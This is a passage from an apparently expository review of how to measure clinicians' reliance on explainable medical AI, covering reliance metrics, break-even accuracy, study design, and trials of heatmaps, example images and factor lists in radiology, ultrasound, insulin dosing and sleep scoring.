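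Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen by doctors who had only the records. For doctors who also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were, but their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Closeness to the advice is an imperfect measure of the AI's influence, because some doctors would have chosen the same dose anyway. There is also no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study cannot show whether following the AI was wise.

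Self-reports are sometimes informative. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved with them. In the fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, how much people said they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.43), which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

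Researchers who want to know whether decisions improved have to measure the decisions. Asking people to predict the AI's answer is not a substitute, because someone may predict a model's mistakes well and still accept them when making a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned against relying on such prediction tasks or on subjective measures.

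### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates that a pregnancy has lasted 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and revises their own to 215. The weight of advice is (200 − 215) / (200 − 220) = 0.75, so the sonographer moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means no change, and 1 means the person adopted the model's estimate. The weight is negative if they moved away from the model's estimate and above 1 if they overshot it.

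The measure becomes erratic when the participant's first estimate is close to the model's. If the sonographer had begun at 219 days and changed to 215, the weight would be −4, although the answer moved by only four days. Nicolson and colleagues left out cases in which the model and the participant already roughly agreed. Averages can also hide different behavior, because a mean of 0.5 could come from someone who always moves halfway to the advice or from someone who fully adopts the advice half the time and otherwise ignores it.

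A high weight is desirable only if the advice is good. Nicolson and colleagues therefore make two comparisons:

The user relied on the model if |final − model| < |first − model|

The model was better if |model − truth| < |first − truth|

| | Model better than the user's first estimate | Model no better |
|---|---|---|
| User relied on it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| User did not rely on it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

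If the true figure is 205 days, the model was wrong by 15 days and the sonographer's first estimate by 5. The sonographer over-relied on the model by moving the estimate towards it, which doubled the error to 10 days.

A change to 208 days would also count as over-reliance, even though it would have reduced the error to 3 days. This is because the definition is based on the model's error and the user's initial error, not the error of the final estimate. The truth lay between the two estimates, so a small move towards the model's worse estimate, with a weight of 0.25, would have given exactly the right answer. Researchers should report the error of the final estimates as well as the types of reliance.

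The participants also gave their first estimates at least a day before they saw the model's. People seldom give the same estimate twice, so some of the apparent change in their estimates could be ordinary variation. A group that repeats the task without advice would show how much estimates vary on their own.

### Yes-or-no decisions

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios for decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Both require the user to answer before seeing the advice.

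relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In this invented example, a doctor judges 100 scans.

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
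| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/30, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Working alone, the doctor would have been right on 65 scans and the AI on 75, so the two together did no better than the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone, so this doctor's reliance just misses their standard.

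An older measure counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that measure, the doctor over-relied on 10 of 25 scans, or 40%. But on five of those ten, the doctor was already wrong before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those five, which gives 5 of 20, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used the older approach and ten used the newer one, so readers need to check the definition before comparing rates of over-reliance.

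Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change the result, because they may stick to what they have already said. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, raise this problem and add that many real decisions involve no independent judgement before the advice appears. Nagendran and colleagues avoided asking for a first answer by showing the same patient to different doctors under different conditions and comparing the doses they chose. This design measures how much advice changes a group's doses, but doesn't show which doctors changed their minds.

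### Confidence and accuracy

Doctors who feel sure of an answer are less likely to look again, so their confidence should match their accuracy. Suppose the doctor in the example reports being 90% sure about 50 scans and gets 40 right, then reports being 70% sure about the other 50 and gets 35 right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group, 10 points below the stated confidence, and 70% in the second, where there is no gap. The average gap is 5 points.

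Researchers should check whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A doctor who is right about 75% of scans and claims to be 75% sure about every one has no gap, but those confidence ratings don't show which scans need a second look.

If participants earn points or money for their stated confidence, the scoring should reward honesty. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. In one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A doctor who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying so, but 0.7 × 0.1²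 + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for claiming 90%.

Many studies instead measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, as Nicolson and colleagues did. Researchers can then see whether confidence rises, but not whether a 4 is too high, because a 4 does not correspond to any particular rate of accuracy.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate results

Two explanations can raise overall accuracy equally yet have opposite effects, as Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary pair. The table shows their example for 100 decisions, 70 of which the AI gets right.

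| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Explanation A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With explanation A, people catch all of the AI's mistakes but also reject much of its good advice, while with explanation B they catch none of the mistakes. The two would look interchangeable in a study that reported only the rise from 50% to 60%, but a hospital that relies on clinicians to stop dangerous advice could not use B.

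People can become more accurate simply by agreeing with the AI more often, as in the earlier example of persuasive explanations. With this AI, accuracy rises from 50% when people follow a random half of the advice to 70% when they follow all of it.

Experiments have found that explanations can affect people's use of right advice and their resistance to wrong advice differently. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were better at switching to right advice than people who saw a list of features, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people who had no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell only from 71.9% to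 69.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

### The break-even accuracy

Separate results make it possible to calculate how accurate an AI must be for its explanations to help. Let a be the AI's accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions by g when the advice is right and lowers it by l when the advice is wrong. The average change is:

a × g − (1 − a) × l

This is positive when a × (g + l) is greater than l, so the explanation helps on average only if:

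a > l / (g + l)

If an explanation raises decision accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI's advice is right and lowers it by 15 when the advice is wrong, the AI must be right 75% of the time (15/20) for the explanation to break even. Average decision accuracy would rise by 3 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time and fall by 3 points with one that is right 60% of the time.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 40.0% to 37.7%. Since the gain is 4.7 points and the loss 2.3, explanations help on balance if the AI is right more than about 33% of the time, as almost any useful AI would be.

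But that figure is very uncertain. The study's 95% confidence interval for wrong advice runs from a loss of about 8.5 points to an improvement of about 4. A loss of 8.5 would put the break-even accuracy at 64%, while an improvement would mean the explanations helped at any accuracy. The study also found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The inequality reverses for an intervention that makes people more sceptical. In the experiment with photographs of meals described earlier, cognitive forcing lowered performance by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing would therefore help overall only if the AI's accuracy were below 19/24, or about 79%.

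Mistakes also differ in cost. If a mistake after wrong advice does c times as much harm as a mistake after right advice, the loss counts c times:

a > c × l / (g + c × l)

With the gain of 4.7 and the loss of 2.3, weighting losses five times as heavily as gains raises the break-even accuracy from 33% to 71%. In medicine, the harm from an error usually depends on whether the doctor misses a disease or treats a healthy person. A researcher should calculate the changes separately for sick and healthy patients, multiply each by its weight and by how often it occurs, and add them up.

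Accuracy can also be the wrong score when one kind of error is worse than another. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and skipping the biopsy is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.1, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10%. For patients with a 20% chance, four out of five biopsies will find nothing, and a study that scored only accuracy would count those sound decisions as errors.

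The break-even formula assumes that g and l stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, but they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on a highly capable AI and under-relied on a weaker one. Clinicians who rarely see wrong advice may stop checking for it, so an explanation that did little harm in an experiment where the AI often erred could do more harm in a hospital where errors are rare. The formula is most reliable for accuracies close to the one the researchers tested.

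### Designing the study

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare explained advice with the same advice without an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues did this and found that the explanation added nothing measurable. If they had compared explained advice only with records without advice, they might have credited the explanation with the whole 85 ml shift in fluid. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* also compared records alone, plain advice and explained advice, but with only eight clinicians, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

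The order of the conditions can also affect the results. Every participant in the study by Nicolson and colleagues saw the model's estimates before the explanations, so some of the later change could be due to practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the order or assigning different people to each condition.

A study also needs enough wrong advice to measure how often clinicians catch it. If 30 clinicians each judge 20 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, only about 30 of the 600 judgements will involve wrong advice. The share of errors they catch would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. If half the advice were wrong, there would be 300 such judgements and the margin would shrink to about 6 points. Both margins are too narrow, because judgements by the same clinician tend to be alike.

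Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those each participant saw. This gave them enough errors without inventing any, so the explanations for the wrong answers were ones the system really produced. However, participants met errors far more often than they would in normal use. Researchers can correct the overall average by weighting the results for right and wrong advice by how often each normally occurs, but they cannot correct for any extra suspicion the errors caused.

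Most studies also recruit participants who are poorly suited to research questions about medicine. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 recruited lay people or novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Even qualified participants may face an unfamiliar task. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, asked sonographers to judge a fetus's age by eye, although they normally work it out from measurements.

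Simulated wards come closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin and reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis, then prescribed treatment when a researcher playing the nurse asked for it. Some of the AI's advice was deliberately unsafe. Including unsafe advice partly solves the problem of having no single correct dose, because doctors can often agree that a dose is dangerous even when they disagree about the best one. Other doctors who tried out the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which also used a physical simulation, recorded doctors' prescriptions before and after they saw the advice and found a change in 105 of 228 trials.

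A placebo explanation can show whether an explanation's content matters. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, some people judging hotel reviews saw the AI's answer with randomly highlighted words. According to a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random ones by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any explanation, whatever its content. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their results.

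Researchers can also pair correct advice with a faulty reason, such as a fall in blood pressure that never happened. If clinicians accept this advice as often as they do when the reason is correct, they are probably not checking the reason, and a correct reason would do little to protect them from wrong advice.

### The best achievable use of the advice

A small gain from an explanation is hard to interpret without knowing how much gain was possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one, the baseline, is the result of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. The upper one, the benchmark, is the result of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, given everything visible in the case, and follows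 whichever is more likely to be right.

In the example with 100 scans, the baseline is the AI's accuracy of 75%. The doctor and the AI disagree on 50 scans. Suppose 30 of these are sharp, and the AI is right on 24 of them and the doctor on 6. The other 20 are blurred, and the AI is right on 6 and the doctor on 14. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, and get 38 of the 50 right. Adding the 45 scans that both get right gives a benchmark of 83%.

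The real doctor reached 75%, 8 points below the ideal 83%. Guo and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The doctor followed the AI on 20 of the 50 disagreements, when the ideal number was 30. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 20 times would do so only on sharp scans and reach 77%. The drop from 83% to 77% is the reliance loss, from following the AI too seldom. The remaining 2 points are the discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong scans.

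Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss, but the doctor needs information about individual scans to reduce the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. They found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved little.

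The reference points can also show that a task is unsuitable. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was nearly as good as the ideal combination of the two. The experiment could show whether explanations made people follow the AI, but it was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together.

Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to explanations. An explanation calculated only from the case and the model's output gives no new information to an ideal user who already has both. It can benefit real people only by helping them use information they would otherwise miss or misuse. Researchers can therefore estimate the largest possible benefit before recruiting anyone, by comparing the best decisions someone could make using the case information with the best they could make knowing only how common each outcome is.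 After collecting people's decisions without the explanation, they can also estimate how much of that benefit is left to gain.

In a reanalysed task where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already worked out, so it was predictable that they would not improve decisions. Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A sign that the model is unreliable in a certain kind of case can make people depend more on their own knowledge, even if it does not show which answer is right.

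The benchmark's accuracy depends on the data used to calculate it. Every X-ray is different, so a program that treats each one as unique can appear to predict every outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside. A benchmark based only on records will also be too low if a clinician at the bedside notices something missing from them.

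### The CLIX-M checklist

Journals and hospitals have no standard way to report on explanations in medical AI. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 14-item checklist for explainable AI (XAI). Developers state the explanation's purpose, then report details such as its consistency, uncertainty and limitations, and what it reveals about bias. Clinicians rate its relevance, coherence and usefulness for action on four-point scales.

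The checklist makes some omissions harder to overlook. Developers who follow it compare the main factors behind right and wrong predictions, which may reveal why the model fails. They also check whether different explanation methods agree, since methods can conflict, as they did in the two lists for the intensive care patient.

But none of the 14 items requires researchers to measure whether clinicians rely on the advice appropriately or make more accurate decisions. Plausible explanations also score higher on several items. Coherence means agreement with clinicians' reasoning, and the item called "correctness" compares an explanation with a known answer, such as the diseased region of an image. A heatmap that faithfully showed a model relying on a hospital's tag in the image would score badly on both.

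Brankovic and colleagues advise showing users only highly relevant factors that they can act on, with others as optional context at most. This could hide a fault, because a designer might remove the 3 a.m. blood test from the deterioration score's list while the score continued to use it. Brankovic and colleagues describe their checklist as provisional and plan to revise it through a wider survey of experts. The revision would be an opportunity to add an item on how well clinicians decide with and without the explanation.

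## Trials of heatmaps, similar cases and lists of factors

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians can use a heatmap to catch a faulty model. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Two cases came without AI advice, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's scores for the three diseases, and the last came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

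In three of the six AI cases, the scores came from an ordinary model. In the other three, the researchers used a model deliberately biased about one disease. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three such models, and each clinician saw one of them. One always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always predicted COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

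Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the registration, a heatmap appeared only when the model scored a disease above 50 out of 100. Clinicians could therefore see why the model flagged a disease, but not why it ruled one out.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

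| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss that the biased models caused, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have recovered as much as about 7 points, nearly two-thirds of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it.

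The same figures give a rough estimate of how biased a model can be before clinicians would do better without it. Suppose a share b of a hospital's patients belong to the group the model gets wrong. Without heatmaps, the average change in accuracy is (1 − b) × 2.9 − b × 11.3, which reaches zero when b is about 20%. With heatmaps, it reaches zero at about 33%. The heatmaps may have made a partly biased model a little safer, but neither estimate is precise.

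### Why the heatmaps did not warn readers

The researchers had expected heatmaps to help clinicians recover some of their accuracy. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heatmaps were meant to be obvious, because they marked areas of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap from a model that had learned to predict age, though the researchers presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. The heatmap highlighted the collar bones, the other bones of the chest and the spine. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

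To recognise that picture as a warning, a clinician must notice that the colour lies outside the lungs and realise that it marks the model's evidence. They must then conclude that the score is worthless for this patient and go back to their own reading of the case. Knowing that thinning bones reveal a patient's age would also help. A caption such as "bone density" might have made the fault easier to recognise, although the researchers did not test one.

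Some clinicians may hardly have looked at the heatmap. In the interviews described earlier, people were less interested in reasons when they agreed with the answer. Pneumonia is common in very old patients and heart failure is common in people with obesity, so two of the three biases produced answers that a clinician could easily believe. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether a clinician ignored the heatmap or misread it.

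The Hospitalist reports that most of the damage came from a loss of specificity, with clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. This follows from the trial's design, because every planted bias raised a score. A model that wrongly gave low scores might do a different kind of harm, and under the trial's rules clinicians would have seen no heatmap with its mistakes.

The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a survey instead of treating patients. They saw the biased model only three times. A clinician who used it every day might eventually notice that it kept highlighting bones.

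### Marked regions or a similar image

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of explanation for chest X-rays. One was a box around the region that supported the AI's advice, much like a simplified heatmap. The other, an example-based explanation, showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. The 220 participants were American physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, who were still in specialist training.

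Each physician examined eight X-rays. After looking at each one, they saw advice from an invented system called ChestAId, which the researchers described as comparable to an expert. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Physicians could accept, edit or reject it.

| | Marked region | Similar image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
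| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Marked regions had a clear advantage when the AI's advice was right and a small disadvantage when it was wrong. The disadvantage could be due to chance, and only 429 of the 1,735 judgements involved wrong advice. If both differences were real, marked regions would lead to more correct diagnoses with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. If a mistake after wrong advice did five times as much harm as one after right advice, the AI would have to be right more than about 63% of the time for marked regions to do less harm overall.

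Two of the eight cases account for more than half the advantage of marked regions over similar images. When the advice correctly named a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a marked region got it right, compared with 46% of those with a similar image. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A box on the image shows the physician where to check for a fracture, while an image of another patient's fracture is much less helpful for finding it. The two forms of explanation did about equally well for pneumonia in the right upper lobe and for a collapsed right lung.

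The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification". They measured how far a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice and divided that by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a high score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and slow decisions of either kind give scores near zero. Marked regions led to higher simple trust than similar images did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

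This measure cannot fully show that physicians skipped their checks. A physician who agrees completely after 20 seconds scores 5% per second, and one who agrees completely after 25 seconds scores 4%. Comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking at a box, so reading time could explain part of the difference. Still, physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, which suggests that they seldom stopped to look again when the advice was wrong.

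The AI's stated confidence also affected the results, although the researchers had chosen it at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, internal and emergency medicine physicians did better with marked regions only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The number may not have been the cause, because for high confidence the researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical images. Neither the form of explanation nor the stated confidence had a clear effect on how useful physicians said the advice was, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

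Three experienced radiologists made all the explanations by hand. No model was involved, so the boxes could be neither faithful nor unfaithful, and they were probably neater than real heatmaps. The results show how physicians respond to well-made explanations, and an actual system may do worse.

The trial also had no group that saw advice without an explanation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, describe an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues that included such a group. In that experiment, 223 physicians read X-rays with or without marks that explained the advice. When the advice was correct, the marks improved the accuracy of physicians from internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042), but radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12).

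### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

The average result of a trial can hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with its estimates and explanations. Each explanation matched parts of the new image with similar parts of training images. The model based its estimates on these similarities, and four of them accounted for about 80% of its reasoning on average.

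The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations, but this further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

Six participants improved when the explanations appeared and four got worse. The table shows some of their comments next to the change in their average error, where a minus sign means an improvement.

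| Change in error | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|
| −7.1 days | They showed which area the model was using, which improved trust and understanding |
| −7.1 days | They showed where to look, but were sometimes "completely off" |
| −2.8 days | They had little influence, and some related to fetuses of a completely different age |
| −0.2 days | The heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image" |
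| +1.2 days | They did not make clear sense, so the participant relied on their own skill |
| +4.4 days | They "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |
| +4.6 days | It was interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate |

The participant who lost interest stopped revealing the model's estimates. Before the explanations, 97% of that person's estimates fell within the model's range, compared with 69% afterwards. Because the model was much more accurate than the participants, this person's estimates became several days less accurate. The explanation had put the participant off good advice, as the 3 a.m. blood test might do.

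The participants had to judge age without their usual measurements and had never used heatmaps before. The participant whose error changed by only 0.2 days objected that the model was using part of the skull where ultrasound produces too much interference to read, then added that "maybe the algorithm can". This was a sensible response to a surprising reason, because the model might have found a real signal there or might have been relying on an artefact, and the participant could not tell which.

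The person at the top of the table improved because their agreement with the more accurate model rose from 49% to 98%. That would have reduced the error regardless of the quality of the explanations.

Participants' comments did not consistently match their results. One participant could make little sense of some explanations but improved by 2.8 days, while another found the explanations interesting but did worse than anyone. Small changes in error mean little, because two participants who stayed within the model's range on every image, both before and after the explanations appeared, still had changes of −1.1 and +0.4 days.

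Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, usefully predicted who would benefit. Participants' confidence rose slightly when the explanations appeared, but their trust in the model did not change significantly. Their average rating of how comfortable they were with the idea of using such a tool in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start to 3.5 at the end.

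The study recorded only first reactions. Clinicians who used the explanations for months might learn when to disregard them, but there is little evidence on this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found ten studies that told participants how well they were doing. Their tasks included judging beer reviews, predicting basketball games and sorting recyclables, and the only clearly medical one used images of livers.

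### Factors behind an insulin dose

Some researchers change the explanations to match clinical reasoning more closely. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* does this for a model that recommends insulin doses to hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the factors behind a dose, including pairs of factors that act together. Doctors reviewed the lists, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on the explanation method. They repeated this until the doctors agreed that the explanations made medical sense.

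Three endocrinologists then judged the original and final explanations for 40 cases, in shuffled order and without being told which was which. They rated more of the final version's factors as correct. But "correct" meant that a factor, its direction and its size agreed with medical knowledge, so this was a test of plausibility.

The dosing model stayed the same throughout. The method looks for an explanation that reproduces the model's doses and also satisfies the medical constraints. When these aims conflict, a strong constraint can make the explanation reproduce the doses less accurately. Some constraints concerned missing records, and the researchers checked how often missing items appeared in the explanations before and after adding them. If the model reacts to a missing test, as the pneumonia model reacted to missing urea values, an explanation that omits this hides a real influence.

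In the test with eight clinicians mentioned earlier, the junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the system's help, while the seniors' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident, so the seniors felt surer of decisions that were about as accurate as before. With so few participants, the difference between juniors and seniors might not appear in a larger test, although it resembles Gaube's finding that marks on X-rays helped physicians who were not radiologists.

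### Reviewing sleep recordings

When an explanation appears may matter as much as its form. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who score sleep recordings. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Each scored about twelve hours of recordings, partly alone and partly with an AI's help. The help was either plain or transparent, and was given either from the start or as a check after scoring.

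Transparent help did best as a later check. The median score for finding individual arousals was then about 30% higher than with plain help. Later checks also improved the total count of arousals, which doctors use in diagnosis. But transparent help and later checks both took more time, and most participants preferred having the AI from the start because it was faster. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

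A later check resembles the designs described earlier in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The scorers had already marked the recording themselves, so they could re-examine the few seconds where they and the AI disagreed. This is much less work than checking a whole night, and the explanation could help with those seconds.

The transparent version displayed the AI's confidence, the threshold for counting an arousal, and attributions showing which recording channels had influenced the AI. The confidence display alone could have produced the gain, since a scorer who sees that the AI only just crossed its threshold for a mark knows to doubt that mark.

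The choice of reference answers also matters because experts at different institutions often disagree about arousals. When Kraft and colleagues compared scores with the clinical standard used to train the AI, both the AI alone and the human-AI teams clearly beat unaided experts. A scorer who adopted the AI's habits would move towards that standard. The teams' advantage could be useful to a clinic that wants consistent scoring, but it is weaker evidence that the scorers found arousals they had overlooked.

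### Explanations in routine care

Clinicians in an experiment know their answers are being studied, and they usually have little else to do. Few studies have observed them on an ordinary shift. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an emergency department that built an AI with heatmaps into its normal work. The model was highly accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to it.

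There are several possible reasons for this, and each would call for a different remedy. The physicians may already have reached the right diagnosis in most cases, leaving an accurate model little to add. They may have been too busy to study a heatmap, or may have looked at it and disagreed. The result also means that the heatmaps did not lead these physicians into new mistakes, which is somewhat reassuring after the results with biased models.

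Another study in the same review tested concept-based explanations of fetal ultrasound with 46 clinicians and included validation at six hospitals. Clinicians found the explanations that outlined parts of the image useful in 72.4% of cases, a figure that measures only acceptance.

The insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. Clinicians there see a recommended dose and can click a button to see the ten most important factors behind it. A hospital with such a button could run an informative trial at little cost by randomly hiding the list from some clinicians, then comparing their prescriptions and their patients' blood sugar with those of clinicians who can still see it.

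### What 51 imaging studies found

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 included heatmaps or other attributions. For each outcome, the table shows the direction of the results in the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
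| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are best for usefulness, which researchers mostly measured by asking clinicians. They are worst for safety, which only six studies tested directly. In one of these, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In another, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer. The two studies with positive results both used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting contrasting arguments.

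Some of the 23 positive results for decisions combine the benefit of the AI's answer with that of its explanation. Ud Din and colleagues include the study of 35 neurosurgeons described earlier. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's advice alone, and 88.5% with advice and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, so this study is poor evidence that explanations improve decisions.

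Most of the studies are small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer. One study had 118 participants, but they were not experts, and another was a survey of 97 clinicians that could not measure any effect on diagnosis. These two account for a quarter of the 861 people in the review. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They automatically gave the high rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

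### How small studies distort the count

Counting positive and negative results gives a study of eight people the same weight as a study of 200. It also favours overestimated effects. Suppose an explanation improves accuracy by 2 percentage points, and a study with ten clinicians has a standard error of 4 points. A measured gain would be statistically significant only if it were at least about 8 points, four times the real gain. With 100 clinicians, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and a measured gain of 2.5 points would be significant.

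If journals publish the small studies with striking results and researchers don't submit the others, readers will see many large gains and few failures. It is also common to mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. A small study, like the ultrasound study, may have been unable to detect a useful effect.

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect varied with the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

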